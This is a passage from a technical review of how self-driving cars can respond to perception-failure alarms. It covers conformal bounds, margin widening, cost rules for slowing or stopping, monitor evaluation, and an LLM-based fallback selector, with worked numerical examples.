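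If an alarm warns of missed objects, the planner can raise the assumed chance that someone is there, by an amount that depends on the monitor. With the lidar monitor of Yatbaz and colleagues set to catch 95% of the misses, 18% of the frames with an alarm contain a miss, compared with 15% of all frames, so the alarm adds little information. With the monitor set to catch half of the misses, the share is 27%.

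If the missed road user is equally likely to be anywhere across the monitor's 11 m corridor, the chance that it is in the path of a 1.9 m wide car is about 0.18 × 1.9/11, or 3%. The estimate is crude, but a 3% chance of a person in the path is far too high to ignore. The car would have to slow down for most of the drive unless another sensor showed the path was clear.

The planner can also place hypothetical road users in areas the car cannot see. Suppose the car passes a parked van with w metres between the van and the car's path. A pedestrian who steps out at 2 m/s reaches the path w/2 seconds after coming into view. At speed v, the car can stop in time if she appears at least 0.5v + v²/8 metres ahead, with the usual delay and firm braking. Its front gets past her first if she appears at most v·w/2 metres ahead. To leave no distance at which both fail, the speed must satisfy

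v ≤ 4w − 4.

Three metres of clearance allow 8 m/s (29 km/h), two metres allow 4 m/s, and one metre allows no speed. Drivers can pass parked vans at one metre every day because people rarely step out at that moment. A planner that treats every possible hidden pedestrian as real would therefore get stuck on many ordinary streets. If the alarm gives a location, the planner needs to assume only one hypothetical road user at that spot. SPARQ scores plans this way.

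Speed and following distance are the most general adjustments. Suppose the car in spray has slowed to its limit of 16 m/s and follows the van at the same speed, and both can brake at 4 m/s². With exact measurements, the car needs a gap of 8 m to cover its half-second delay. If the van's speed may be 2 m/s lower than measured and its position 2 m closer, the car needs 17.5 m. Adding the extra 9.5 m takes almost five seconds if the car drives 2 m/s slower than the van. If the van can brake at 8 m/s² and the car still only at 4 m/s², the car needs 24 m with exact measurements and about 30 m with the uncertain ones.

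### A worst-case limit and a probabilistic one

Let x be the car's position, Y the positions of all other road users and ε a safety distance. The constraint function

c(x, Y) = min_j ‖x − Y_j‖ − ε

is negative if the car is closer than ε to anyone. A worst-case planner requires

c(x_τ, Y) ≥ 0 for every Y in S_τ and every planned time τ,

where S_τ contains all the positions that the planner treats as possible. Widening the uncertainty means enlarging S_τ. A probabilistic planner instead requires

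Pr(c(x_τ, Y_τ) ≥ 0 at every planned time τ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the risk it may take.

The worst-case form, such as a reachable tube, gives a pedestrian's unlikely dash into the road the same weight as a stroll along the pavement. The probabilistic form can exclude the dash if it is rare enough, provided the probabilities are right. Conformal methods combine the two by building a set S_τ that contains the true positions with probability 1 − δ, then applying the worst-case constraint to that set. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that methods of both kinds usually assume perfect perception.

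### How a growing set closes the road

Suppose the detector last saw a pedestrian one second ago, with a position error of up to 0.5 m, and her top speed is 2 m/s. At a time t seconds from now, she may be anywhere within

r(t) = 0.5 + 2(1 + t) metres

of her last known position. Two seconds from now, the radius is 6.5 m. If she was standing at the kerb of a road 7 m wide, the circle leaves the following width free:

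| Time from now | Radius | Free width of road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.5 m | 4.5 m |
| 1 s | 4.5 m | 2.5 m |
| 1.3 s | 5.1 m | 1.9 m |
| 2 s | 6.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 3 s | 8.5 m | none |

Even if the oncoming lane is empty, a car 1.9 m wide can pass her only within the next 1.3 s, so at 10 m/s it must be within 13 m of her. With a fresh sighting, it would have 2.3 s, or 23 m.

If the car is 30 m away, it would reach her after 3 s, by which time the circle covers the whole road, so the only plan left is to stop. Firm braking takes 17.5 m and 3 s. By then the near edge of the circle is 21.5 m from the car's starting point, so the car stops with 4 m to spare. Two seconds later, the circle reaches the stationary car. The planner therefore has to count standing still as safe, or it would have no valid plan.

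The road stays blocked if the car slows down without stopping. At 5 m/s, it would reach her after 6 s, when the circle's radius is 14.5 m. A lower speed does shorten the forecast the car needs. To be sure of stopping, it must predict 3 s ahead at 10 m/s but only 1.75 s ahead at 5 m/s. Slowing down also gives the detector more time to find her again, and a single reliable sighting shrinks the circle's radius to 0.5 m. If the detector does not recover, a car relying on degraded prediction eventually stops.

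### Conformal bounds on motion forecasts

A car would stop often if it assumed that other road users could move at top speed in any direction, so planners generally use forecasts of likely movement instead. According to the survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026), older forecasters such as the Kalman filter estimate their own uncertainty but typically assume a particular motion model and error distribution. Neural forecasters need fewer assumptions, but many do not provide calibrated uncertainty estimates.

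Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, add a bound to any forecaster. They run it on recorded scenes and measure how far its forecasts were from the true positions at each future time. They sort these errors and choose a bound C_τ by rank, as in the earlier lidar example. If Ŷ_τ is the forecast, the planner must satisfy

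c(x_τ, Ŷ_τ) ≥ C_τ,

which means keeping the distance ε + C_τ from every forecast position.

A drive has many steps, and the bound has to hold at all of them. The chance that at least one of T steps fails is no greater than the sum of their individual chances, so the method allows each step a failure rate of only δ/T. With n recorded scenes, the rank becomes

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ/T)⌉.

In the main driving test, n = 1,500, δ = 0.05 and T = 30, so k = 1,499 and the bound is the second-largest recorded error.

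Lindemann and colleagues simulated a junction in CARLA with four pedestrians who walked at random speeds. The car planned twice a second and looked five seconds ahead. In 100 runs of 30 seconds, it violated the safety distance once. In a separate simulation of a mobile robot and three pedestrians, the bounds held at every step in 498 of 500 test recordings, well above the required 95%, which suggests the bounds were wider than necessary.

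The CARLA result is encouraging, but the test departed from the theory. The theorem assumes that the planner finds a valid plan at every step, and Lindemann and colleagues added slack to the constraint so that one could always be found. For each forecast length, they used the smallest of the bounds calculated at different times. With T = 30 and two steps a second, the guarantee also covers only 15 s of each run.

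A 5% risk per 15 s would permit 12 violations an hour, far too many for a real car. Limiting violations to one in 1,000 hours would require about 7.2 million independent recordings with this method, even in unchanged conditions. Later methods give each recording a single score, its largest scaled error over all steps, so they don't have to divide δ among the steps, but they would still need about 240,000 recordings.

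### Why a normal bound may fail during an alarm

A conformal guarantee holds only on average, so a bound that holds in 95% of moments could fail every time the alarm fires, if the alarm is active only in the other 5%. That case is extreme, but a good monitor raises the alarm when errors are large, so the bound tends to fail more often during alarms than it does on average.

The calibration also assumes that the car's information about the present is correct. Lindemann and colleagues give the forecaster the pedestrians' true past positions. If spray shifts a pedestrian's detected position by 1 m, the forecast starts 1 m off, and a bound based on true positions does not cover that error. An engineer could instead calibrate with the car's own detections as input and measure errors against a more accurate reference system. The bound would then cover both perception and forecasting errors, but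 only for pedestrians the car has detected.

Comparing many plans can also weaken the bound's guarantee. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) calibrates a bound on the predicted motion under a plan, and notes that the guarantee does not hold simultaneously for all the plans a planner considers. If the planner compares 20 plans and each prediction has an independent 5% chance of exceeding its bound, the chance that at least one does is 64%. A planner that chooses the plan that looks safest may well choose one that looks safe because of a prediction error.

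Other people also react to the car. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes a circular problem in which a new driving policy changes how pedestrians behave, which changes the bound, which changes the policy. This matters for degraded driving because a car that slows down and leaves a large gap may encourage a pedestrian to cross. The paper's method alternates between updating the policy and updating the bound. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, uses a similar method and gives conditions under which the process settles. In simulations with two and three agents, success rates improved by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.

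A manufacturer could use recorded alarms to calibrate a separate bound. For a 5% risk over 30 steps, the original method needs at least 599 independent alarm episodes, while using a single score per episode reduces the minimum to 19. Both methods still require the recorded episodes to resemble the next alarm.

### Bounds that adjust while driving

Instead of relying on old recordings, the car can check its recent forecasts and adjust the bound. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, update the permitted failure rate after each step:

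δ_(t+1) = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t),

where e_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, every failure lowers the permitted rate by 0.045 and every success raises it by 0.005. Two failures in a row take it from 0.1 to 0.01, which makes the bound much wider. After a third, the planner uses the largest error that is physically possible.

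This works without assuming that conditions stay the same, but the guarantee is weaker, covering only the average over time and only forecasts one step ahead. With the values above, the average success rate over T steps is at least 0.9 − 3/T. At 20 steps a second, this lower bound is 75% over the first second and 88.5% over ten seconds. The guarantee is therefore weakest right after a sudden change, when it matters most to a car with a new alarm.

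Longer forecasts adapt late because the car can check a three-second forecast only after three seconds, when it has travelled 60 m at 20 m/s. The check also relies on perception. If the detector places a pedestrian 1 m too far left in every frame, the forecast and the later observation share the error, so the measured difference between them stays small. If the detector loses her completely, the car has no observation to compare with the forecast.

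Dixit and colleagues simulated a drone avoiding a thrown frisbee, with 1,000 runs at each of two risk settings. When the planner found a valid plan, the drone avoided the frisbee in at least 99.2% of runs. But it found one in only 84% of runs at one setting and 81% at the other, compared with about 97% for a Kalman filter that assumed bell-shaped errors. Dixit and colleagues attribute these failures to sudden changes in the bounds' size and suggest adding a backup controller. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses similar adaptive bounds to build shields, which restrict a planner's actions around moving agents such as pedestrians.

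Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, try to set the right bound without waiting for errors. They choose a measurable quantity that describes the conditions, such as traffic density or visibility, and train a generative model to produce typical forecasting errors for each value. The car measures the quantity, generates errors to match and calculates a bound C from them. Because the generated errors will not be exactly right, the method adds a correction:

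C_robust = C + Δ(r),

where r limits how far the real error distribution may be from the generated one. In the version they tested, r is a distance between distributions that limits how far individual errors have to move. If C is 1.4 m and no error has to move by more than 0.6 m, a bound of 2 m is enough.

The simulations used a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles in ten altered environments, five of which the generative model had not seen in training. A planner that followed one fixed plan often violated the safety limit when its bounds came from the original conditions. Replanning at every step reduced collisions, even where the bounds no longer held. With the robust bounds, the planner reached the intended 90% coverage throughout and was almost always safe.

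This is the most promising approach here for known hazards such as rain, but the simulation made the test easier by supplying the measured quantity, the obstacles' average sideways speed, without error. A car with a failing camera would need to measure the conditions with something else, such as a rain sensor. It would also need a value for r, which Rahaman and colleagues estimate from some data gathered in the new conditions or similar ones. An alarm with an unknown cause provides neither the measurement nor the data. Each step took up to half a second to compute, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 10 m.

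### Planning when models disagree

An earlier approach estimates uncertainty from disagreement between models. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained several networks on the same expert driving. Each network q_k gives the likelihood that an expert would choose a plan y in the scene x. The networks tend to agree in familiar scenes and differ in unfamiliar ones, so Filos and colleagues use the variance of log q_k(y | x) as a warning signal. Their planner also uses the individual scores. Its worst-case version chooses

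y* = argmax_y min_k log q_k(y | x),

the plan with the best score from its harshest critic. A milder version maximises the average score. Both also favour plans that lead towards the destination.

Take a roundabout, which none of the networks has seen, and these invented scores:

| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight across | −1 | −1 | −10 | −4 | −10 |
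| Follow the curve | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The averaging planner drives straight across because two networks strongly favour that path, while the worst-case planner follows the curve. Neither slows down just because the networks disagree, so the method chooses a path more cautiously but does not leave more room around other road users.

Filos and colleagues trained the planners in one CARLA town and tested them on new roads and traffic. The table shows how often each planner reached its destination without an accident or traffic offence. The single network is an earlier planner of the same type.

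| Scene | Trials | Single network | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 70 | 74% | 84% | 87% |
| Hills | 40 | 70% | 98% | 88% |
| Busy town | 110 | 47% | 65% | 63% |
| Roundabouts | 50 | 20% | 38% | 42% |

Filos and colleagues define a recovery score as the method's success rate in unfamiliar scenes where planners without an uncertainty estimate fail, but they give no figure for it. Their table allows a rough estimate for roundabouts, where the single network failed in 80% of trials. If the trials are comparable, the worst-case planner succeeded in between 28% and 53% of those failures, depending on how far the two planners' successes overlapped. It therefore recovered fairly often but still failed in most roundabout trials. They acknowledge that the method is not always enough, and suggest handing over to a human or a safe policy when disagreement is high.

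They also recorded the networks' disagreement four seconds before 50 crashes and found it useful as a warning. Later evidence from real traffic is much less favourable. *Shifts* (2021) applied the averaging method to forecasting other vehicles' movements in recordings from Yandex's self-driving cars. The networks were trained on recordings from Moscow in dry weather, and the final test added Tel Aviv, Ann Arbor and wet weather. For one group of five networks, the average forecasting error was 26% higher in the unfamiliar conditions, yet the group's uncertainty separated familiar from unfamiliar scenes with an AUROC of only 0.52, barely better than chance. *Shifts* suggests that traffic is so unpredictable everywhere that it masks the effect of an unfamiliar place. Recognising a new city is a different task from predicting a crash, so this result does not directly contradict the earlier one.

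In an experiment outside driving, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found that disagreement ranked prediction errors fairly well close to the training conditions (correlation 0.678) but barely at all for random actions further away (0.027). *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. Where the data determine the answer, separately trained networks converge, and their disagreement can fall below the true uncertainty. Elsewhere, the size of the disagreement depends on how the engineer initialised the networks. Results were more encouraging in *RESETTLE* (2026), a study of robots that handle objects, where failed attempts showed high disagreement more often than successful ones.

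Disagreement is also a poor guide to missed road users, because networks that receive the same incomplete scene may all predict a clear road. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026), a study of simulated driving with a limited view, warns that hidden vehicles may produce no disagreement if the visible traffic is easy to predict. Disagreement may therefore be good enough to trigger slowing down, but the evidence does not support using it to set how many metres to add to a margin.

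### The cost of wide margins

Lindemann and colleagues describe the robot freezing problem, in which forecasts become so uncertain that a robot finds no way forward. They reduce the problem by replanning with fresh observations, which narrows the uncertainty bounds for each future moment as it approaches. In the mobile robot simulation, replanning lowered the average cost, based on the robot's speed along the route, from 414 to 367. In the CARLA test, planning the whole run at once was impossible.

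*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) measures the downside in closed-loop simulations on nuPlan. It compares two forecasters in an uncertainty-aware planner: Trajectron++, a widely used network, and HAICU, which also accounts for the detector's uncertainty about whether an object is, for example, a car or a cyclist. Higher values are better in every column.

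| Forecaster and horizon | Progress | Time to collision | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, 3 s | 0.85 | 0.89 s | 0.64 |
| Trajectron++, 8 s | 0.43 | 1.19 s | 0.55 |
| HAICU, 3 s | 0.73 | 1.44 s | 0.72 |
| HAICU, 8 s | 0.68 | 2.52 s | 0.79 |

With Trajectron++, extending the forecast to 8 s halved the car's progress and added only 0.3 s to the time to collision, a difference smaller than the reported error. HAICU's forecasts were more concentrated at 8 s, and the car made more progress with a longer time to collision. Wider uncertainty is therefore a poor substitute for information, because it slows the car too much. If a radar can narrow down where a pedestrian might be, adding its data to the forecast is better than enlarging the area she might occupy. These simulations did not include perception alarms, so the car could lose more progress after a real one.

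Freezing is less serious than a wrong bound because a car that stops for too wide a margin has at least slowed down. Freezing still creates the hazards of any stop in traffic, and repeated alarms could make the car useless. The designer can shorten the forecast as the car slows, as long as it still covers the time needed to stop. Shrinking the margin until the planner finds a plan is more dangerous. The slack in the CARLA test is similar because it lets the planner break the safety distance when it cannot keep it. That is tolerable when the obstacle positions are correct and the violation is small, but neither is certain after a perception alarm. If no plan satisfies the wider margins, the car should therefore carry out a stop it has already planned.

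## Choosing between switching and degraded driving

When the alarm goes off, the car has to either try wider margins first or switch straight to a fallback. The table compares these responses with the others, using the times given earlier.

| Response | Information needed | Time to act | Guarantee available | Effect of a false alarm | Effect of a missed fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to a braking controller | Own speed, and obstacle distances from an independent sensor | 40 ms to find obstacles by lidar; 5.5 s to stop from 20 m/s | No collision with stationary or receding obstacles, within the verified range and speed limit | Needless braking in front of following traffic | The nominal system drives on |
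| Follow a fallback plan prepared in advance, as in Fallback-Safe MPC | A valid plan from before the fault, and measurements that survive it | No new planning; then the time to stop | Safety if the alarm is on time, with a calibrated limit on missed alarms | The trip ends | The next fallback plan starts from a wrong estimate |
| Hand over to the driver | Enough perception to keep driving meanwhile | Median 4.6 to 6.1 s without time pressure | None | The driver takes over for nothing | The driver gets no request |
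| Correct the output | The cause of the fault, and an independent check | About 0.3 s to switch sensors, 0.7 s to restore an image | None for the corrected scene | Correction may spoil a good output | The planner uses the faulty output |
| Degraded prediction | A limit on the error, and a detection of each road user | Margins widen at once; opening a gap takes seconds | A probabilistic bound, if the calibration data resemble the fault | Slower progress, or freezing | Normal margins may be too small |

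The choice between switching and degraded prediction depends mostly on what information the car has about the error. Wider margins can cover a position error with a known limit, but if the detector may have missed someone, the car needs to stop or use another sensor.

Most alarms fall between these cases, with some chance that a harmful fault is present. The car then has to weigh that chance against the drawbacks of reacting.

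### A cost rule

Let p be the probability, given the alarm, that the car will have a collision if it carries on as before. Let L be the cost of that collision, a the share of the expected harm that a response averts, and c the cost of the response. Responding is better than continuing if

p·a·L > c.

Take some illustrative numbers. A collision costs 200, a stop costs 1 and averts 90% of the harm, and slowing down costs 0.1 and averts 50%. The expected costs are then

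- continue: 200p
- slow down: 0.1 + 100p
- stop: 1 + 20p

Slowing has a lower expected loss than continuing once p exceeds 0.1%. Stopping also becomes better than continuing at about 0.56%, but slowing is still better than both at that point. Stopping becomes the best choice only when its expected loss, 1 + 20p, is less than that of slowing, 0.1 + 100p, which happens when p is above 0.9/80, or about 1.1%.

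| Probability of a collision | Continue | Slow down | Stop | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.01 | Continue |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.10 | Slow down |
| 2% | 4.00 | 2.10 | 1.40 | Stop |

These costs are invented, and only their ratios matter. If a collision cost 2,000 instead of 200, every threshold would fall to a tenth of its value. A maker would also need different thresholds for different roads. For example, if the hazards of stopping on a motorway raise the cost of a stop from 1 to 5, slowing remains the better choice up to p = 4.9/80, or about 6%.

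The share of harm that each option averts also depends on the fault. Slowing down may avert much more than half of the harm if it gives the car time to detect a pedestrian it had missed, but much less than half if the detector will never recognise the object ahead.

### How often an alarm is real

The probability p is usually much lower than the monitor's detection rate, because harmful faults are rare. Suppose one occurs in 1 of every 100,000 one-second windows, or about once in 28 hours of driving. Suppose also that the monitor detects 95% of these faults and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the other windows.

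Ten million windows contain 100 harmful faults. The monitor catches 95 of them and also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so p, the share of alarms that are real, is about 0.94%. If every undetected fault leads to a collision, then under the rule the vehicle should slow down.

Over all 10 million windows, the loss from collisions would be 20,000 if the car ignored every alarm. The total loss would fall to about 11,500 if the car slowed at every alarm and to about 13,000 if it stopped at every alarm. Stopping prevents more collisions than slowing, but the car would have to stop roughly every 17 minutes.

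Better detection would hardly change this choice, since even a 100% detection rate raises p only to 0.99%. Halving the false-alarm rate raises p to about 1.9%, which makes stopping the better response. If a monitor is meant to stop the vehicle, its maker therefore gains more from removing false alarms than from catching the last few faults. One way to remove them is to ignore failures that do not affect the current plan, as SPARQ tries to do.

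The lidar monitor of Yatbaz and colleagues falls far short of this level. At its sensitive setting, an alarm is only 1.25 times as likely in a frame with a miss as in one without. If the same ratio held for harmful faults, an alarm would raise their probability from 0.001% to 0.00125%, far below the 0.1% that would justify slowing down. Slowing down after an alarm would be justified only where the risk was already about 80 times higher, perhaps in dense spray or beside a school.

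### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability loss

To find out what a monitor is worth, an engineer has to measure what happens to the vehicle after an alarm. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for this. Let f be the perception model, m its monitor and f* a model that makes no mistakes. S is a score for the safety of what follows, and M is a score for progress on the vehicle's task. Averaged over the test cases,

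- safety gain = S(f with m) − S(f)
- residual hazard = S(f*) − S(f with m)
- availability cost = M(f) − M(f with m)

Safety gain is the harm that the monitored system avoids, and residual hazard is the harm that remains. They add up to the hazard of driving without a monitor. Availability loss, as Ferreira and colleagues call it, is the progress that the vehicle gives up.

Guerin and colleagues applied the measures to an emergency braking system in CARLA. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the car brakes if its camera detector finds her in a danger zone ahead. The monitor checks the image for low contrast and the detections for sudden jumps, and stops the car if it finds any anomaly. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels.

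| What the scores count | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor works well as an error detector, catching about three quarters of the errors with few drawbacks, but the results for the car are much worse. Without the monitor, eight runs (about 15%) would have ended in a collision, and it prevented only four of these. It also cut driving time by 80%. Part of that loss occurs because the test ends a run at the first stop, so a car that could resume would lose less. The simulated car also stopped instantly, which overstates the safety gain.

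The two scores have different units, so a designer needs something like the cost rule to combine them. With the costs used above, a monitor that stopped the car once in every run and prevented half of the collisions would be worth using if more than 1% of runs would otherwise end in a collision. The figure is 15% in this test, well above that threshold, but it would be below 1% on almost any real street.

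A false alarm can also reduce safety directly. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor that rejects unsuitable emergency landing sites for a drone. If it rejects every site, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when they scored it on recognising bad sites, but 0.108 when they scored where the drone would land. Rejecting a good site sometimes left the drone with a worse one. A car that rejects a usable lane and stops on a motorway has a similar problem.

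*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* applies these measures to real driving images. Its monitor learns readable rules that link conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast to missed objects. The paper compares this monitor with several standard classifiers and with a monitor that raises alarms at random. Two of the classifiers were no better than the random monitor at catching missed objects in general.

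The results changed sharply when only missed cars directly ahead counted as hazardous. The paper's monitor then reduced availability by just 0.03, but its safety gain was zero. A neural network caught about 85% of the hazard but reduced availability by 0.77, and only about 1 in 160 of its alarms concerned a hazardous miss. The paper presents its own monitor as the better balance, which is hard to accept when it prevented none of the hazardous misses. The results rest on only about ten hazardous images. The total hazard also varies between 0.0038 and 0.0057 when it should be the same for every monitor, so small differences between the monitors mean little.

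Adding more monitors doesn't avoid the trade-off. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) combines three kinds of monitor for a camera system that helps an aircraft land. The perception model made errors on about 20% of the images. Together, the monitors rejected about half of the error sources, with an availability cost of about 0.3. If that figure counts good images rejected, the system rejected roughly three good images for every bad one.

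### Braking at the alarm: *Dual Stress*

*Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) reran simulated crashes with the brakes applied at the moment of the alarm, to test whether acting on that alarm would have prevented that crash. None of the figures above show this.

Chahine and colleagues derive their alarm from the controller. When a model predictive controller plans around obstacles, its solver calculates a multiplier for each obstacle's distance constraint, which measures how much the plan would improve if the constraint were slightly looser. A large multiplier means that the obstacle strongly constrains the plan. They add up the multipliers over the planned time and call the total dual stress.

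Dual stress measures how hard it is to escape, not how close the other car is. In six pairs of tests, another car cut in along exactly the same path relative to the controlled car. The stress stayed at zero when the neighbouring lane was free, but rose to about 14 and triggered the alarm when a third car blocked that lane.

The main test simulated a one-tenth-scale car crossing the paths of six others in 2,000 scenarios. Braking after the scenario started could still have helped in 309 of the 316 collisions. Chahine and colleagues compared their alarm with 15 detectors based on distance, time to collision and required braking. They tuned the alarm and the detectors on separate scenarios to raise false alarms in at most 10% of the harmless ones.

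| Which alarm came in time to brake | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Only dual stress | 85 |
| Only the 15 other detectors | 18 |
| Both | 128 |
| Neither | 78 |

In reruns of the 85 collisions that only dual stress had flagged in time, the car braked fully from the alarm onwards and avoided 82.

This is good evidence that the alarms came early enough to be useful, but weaker evidence that their timing mattered, because the study had no matched control in which the car braked just as hard at moments without an alarm. Braking at almost any point before a crossing makes the car arrive later, perhaps after the other car has gone. Chahine and colleagues say that a control is needed to separate the effect of the alarm from that of braking.

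The reruns also covered only scenarios that had ended in a collision, so they do not show what happens when the car brakes at a false alarm. In crossing traffic, that could leave it in another car's path. The choice of response did matter in a merging test in the same study, where giving way at the alarm was safe but did not increase the clearance, and accelerating took the car off the road.

*Dual Stress* says little about perception failures, because its controller has no constraint, and hence no stress, for a car it has not detected. Even with every car detected, a 100 ms delay, noise and occasional missing measurements raised the number of collisions in which braking could have helped from 309 to 1,066. The share of these collisions that only dual stress caught in time fell from 27.5% to 17.0%.

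The 16% collision rate in the scenarios is also unrealistically high. If only 1 in 100,000 scenarios ended in a collision, and the alarm kept its 69% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, about 1 alarm in 14,500 would be real. Under the cost rule, the vehicle would then not even slow down after an alarm.

### Comparing responses from the same state: *RESCUE*

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot arms, provides part of the comparison that *Dual Stress* lacks. The researchers saved the complete state of a simulated robot and its control software at regular intervals, so they could try different responses from exactly the same starting point. In one branch the robot continued as before, while in another it followed a fixed recovery routine, in which it paused, released its grip and pulled back, and then resumed the task. They ran 128,340 such branches.

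A response that helps one system after an alarm can make another worse. Of 66 failed attempts with one control model, 14 had at least one moment from which continuing had an estimated chance of success of 50% or more. With the recovery routine, 33 did. But the routine did not help a second model, and in two tests with a deliberately weakened model it reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 and from 51 to 41.

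Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated how many false alarms the robot could afford if it stopped and started the task again at every alarm. Let b be the share of attempts that fail, d the share of failures that the monitor detects, s the cost saved by each correct alarm and w the cost wasted by each false one. In this simplified form of their equation, the break-even false-alarm rate is

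f* = b/(1 − b) · d·s/w.

For one monitor, b = 13.7%, d = 87.9%, s = 0.09 and w = 1.24, measured in units of one restart. The break-even false-alarm rate was about 1%, but the monitor's rate was 7.25%, so acting on its alarms cost more than ignoring them. Even for a detector that recognised every failure at the start, the break-even rate was only 2.0% to 3.3%. Standard measures of detection and timing had favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but when the researchers counted the cost of acting, no monitor beat doing nothing in any of the 15 comparisons. Responding to the same alarms with the milder recovery routine instead of a restart cut the excess cost by a factor of between 3 and 13, although it still did not clearly beat doing nothing in the main tests.

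The formula applies directly to cars. With the earlier values and b = 1/100,000, a correct decision to stop saves s = 0.9 × 200 − 1 = 179, and a needless one wastes w = 1. At 95% detection, the break-even false-alarm rate is 0.17%. For slowing down, s is 99.9 and w is 0.1, so the break-even rate is 0.95%. In this example, slowing down is still worthwhile at more than five times the false-alarm rate at which stopping breaks even.

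The robot results should not be applied to cars. Every failure in *RESCUE* was a task that ran out of time, so an early alarm saved only the remaining seconds. An early alarm in a car may save a life, which justifies more false alarms per real fault, but harmful faults are also far rarer on the road. A car at 20 m/s also cannot pause as safely as the robot arm can. But the method of branching from a saved state would work in a driving simulator if the simulated traffic reacted realistically to each response.

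One practical warning does carry over from Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, who set their thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate but found that one type of monitor averaged 26.5% on new tasks. A maker should therefore apply the cost rule to the false-alarm rate it measures in service, not the rate it intended.

### Slowing first and stopping later

The car can start with a mild response and strengthen it if the evidence gets worse, whereas the cost rule treats each alarm as a single decision. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends scaling the response to the remaining physical margin and the severity of the possible harm. If the uncertainty is minor, the car may only need to look again or slow down. If it no longer has a trustworthy estimate of its own state, or has lost a sensor that safety depends on, it may need to switch to its fallback immediately.

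Slowing down gives the car more time to find out whether the alarm is real. Suppose a car at 16 m/s raises an alarm about a possible stationary obstacle 60 m ahead. With the usual half-second delay and firm braking at 4 m/s², it needs 40 m to stop. If it holds its speed, it has 20 m to spare and must decide within 1.25 s. If it instead orders gentle braking at 2 m/s² when the alarm comes, it can wait 3.1 s before ordering firm braking and still stop in time, with the half-second delay applying to each order.

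The car can use those seconds to check another sensor. Suppose p is 0.94% after an alarm, and the lidar then gives a result that is twice as likely with a fault as without one. That raises p to about 1.9%, and the car should stop. If the result is instead ten times as likely without a fault, p falls just below 0.1%, and the car can speed up again. The check should come from a different source, because a second alarm from the same monitor adds little evidence. If the two alarms were independent, p would rise to 90%, but a monitor that raises a false alarm on one frame will probably do so on the next.

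If the obstacle is 40 m away instead of 60 m, the car has no time for a mild response and must brake firmly at once to be sure of stopping. A graded scheme therefore needs a deadline for each step. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* advises designers to specify the signal, threshold, required response and deadline for every condition they monitor. It also advises setting explicit limits on what the machine may do in each degraded mode. For a car, these might be a maximum speed and a ban on overtaking.

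The survey also suggests watching for gradual decline, such as rising uncertainty or frequent replanning, even if no single event counts as a failure. This suits a noisy monitor because a run of weak alarms could slow the car slightly without triggering a stop.

### Letting a language model choose the fallback

A graded scheme sets how strongly the car reacts but not always where it goes. For example, the shoulder may be better than the lane, unless there is a fire on the shoulder. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, which combines a fast alarm with a slower language model that chooses among fallbacks.

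The fast part uses a small language model to turn each observation into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares this vector with stored vectors from normal operation. If e is the new vector and e_i are the stored ones, the simplest anomaly score is

s = −max_i (e_i · e)/(‖e_i‖ ‖e‖).

The detector's score is low if the robot has encountered something similar before. The alarm threshold is a high quantile of the scores from normal operation, so it controls how often ordinary scenes cause an alarm but not how often the detector misses a real anomaly. The detector runs 20 times a second on an onboard computer. Sinha and colleagues report that this is 357 times faster than querying GPT-4 over a network, which implies about 18 s per GPT-4 answer.

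After an alarm, another model describes the camera image in words. A large language model reads the description and either decides that the anomaly is harmless or picks one of several recovery sets, such as an alternative landing site for a drone. Meanwhile, the planner extends the idea behind Fallback-Safe MPC by planning a trajectory to each recovery set and one that continues the task. It takes only actions that keep all of these trajectories possible until the language model's answer is due.

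Delaying the choice until a recovery planner answers requires clear road ahead. If the answer may take 2 s, a car at 20 m/s covers 40 m while it waits and another 60 m while it stops, so it needs 100 m of clear road to wait at full speed. Newer models have not removed the delay. At the median response time of the recovery planner in *AutoAgent0*, the car would need about 154 m. Because half of responses take longer than the median, the planner also needs an upper limit on the delay and a safe default if the answer is late. In most traffic, the car would have to slow down while it waited.

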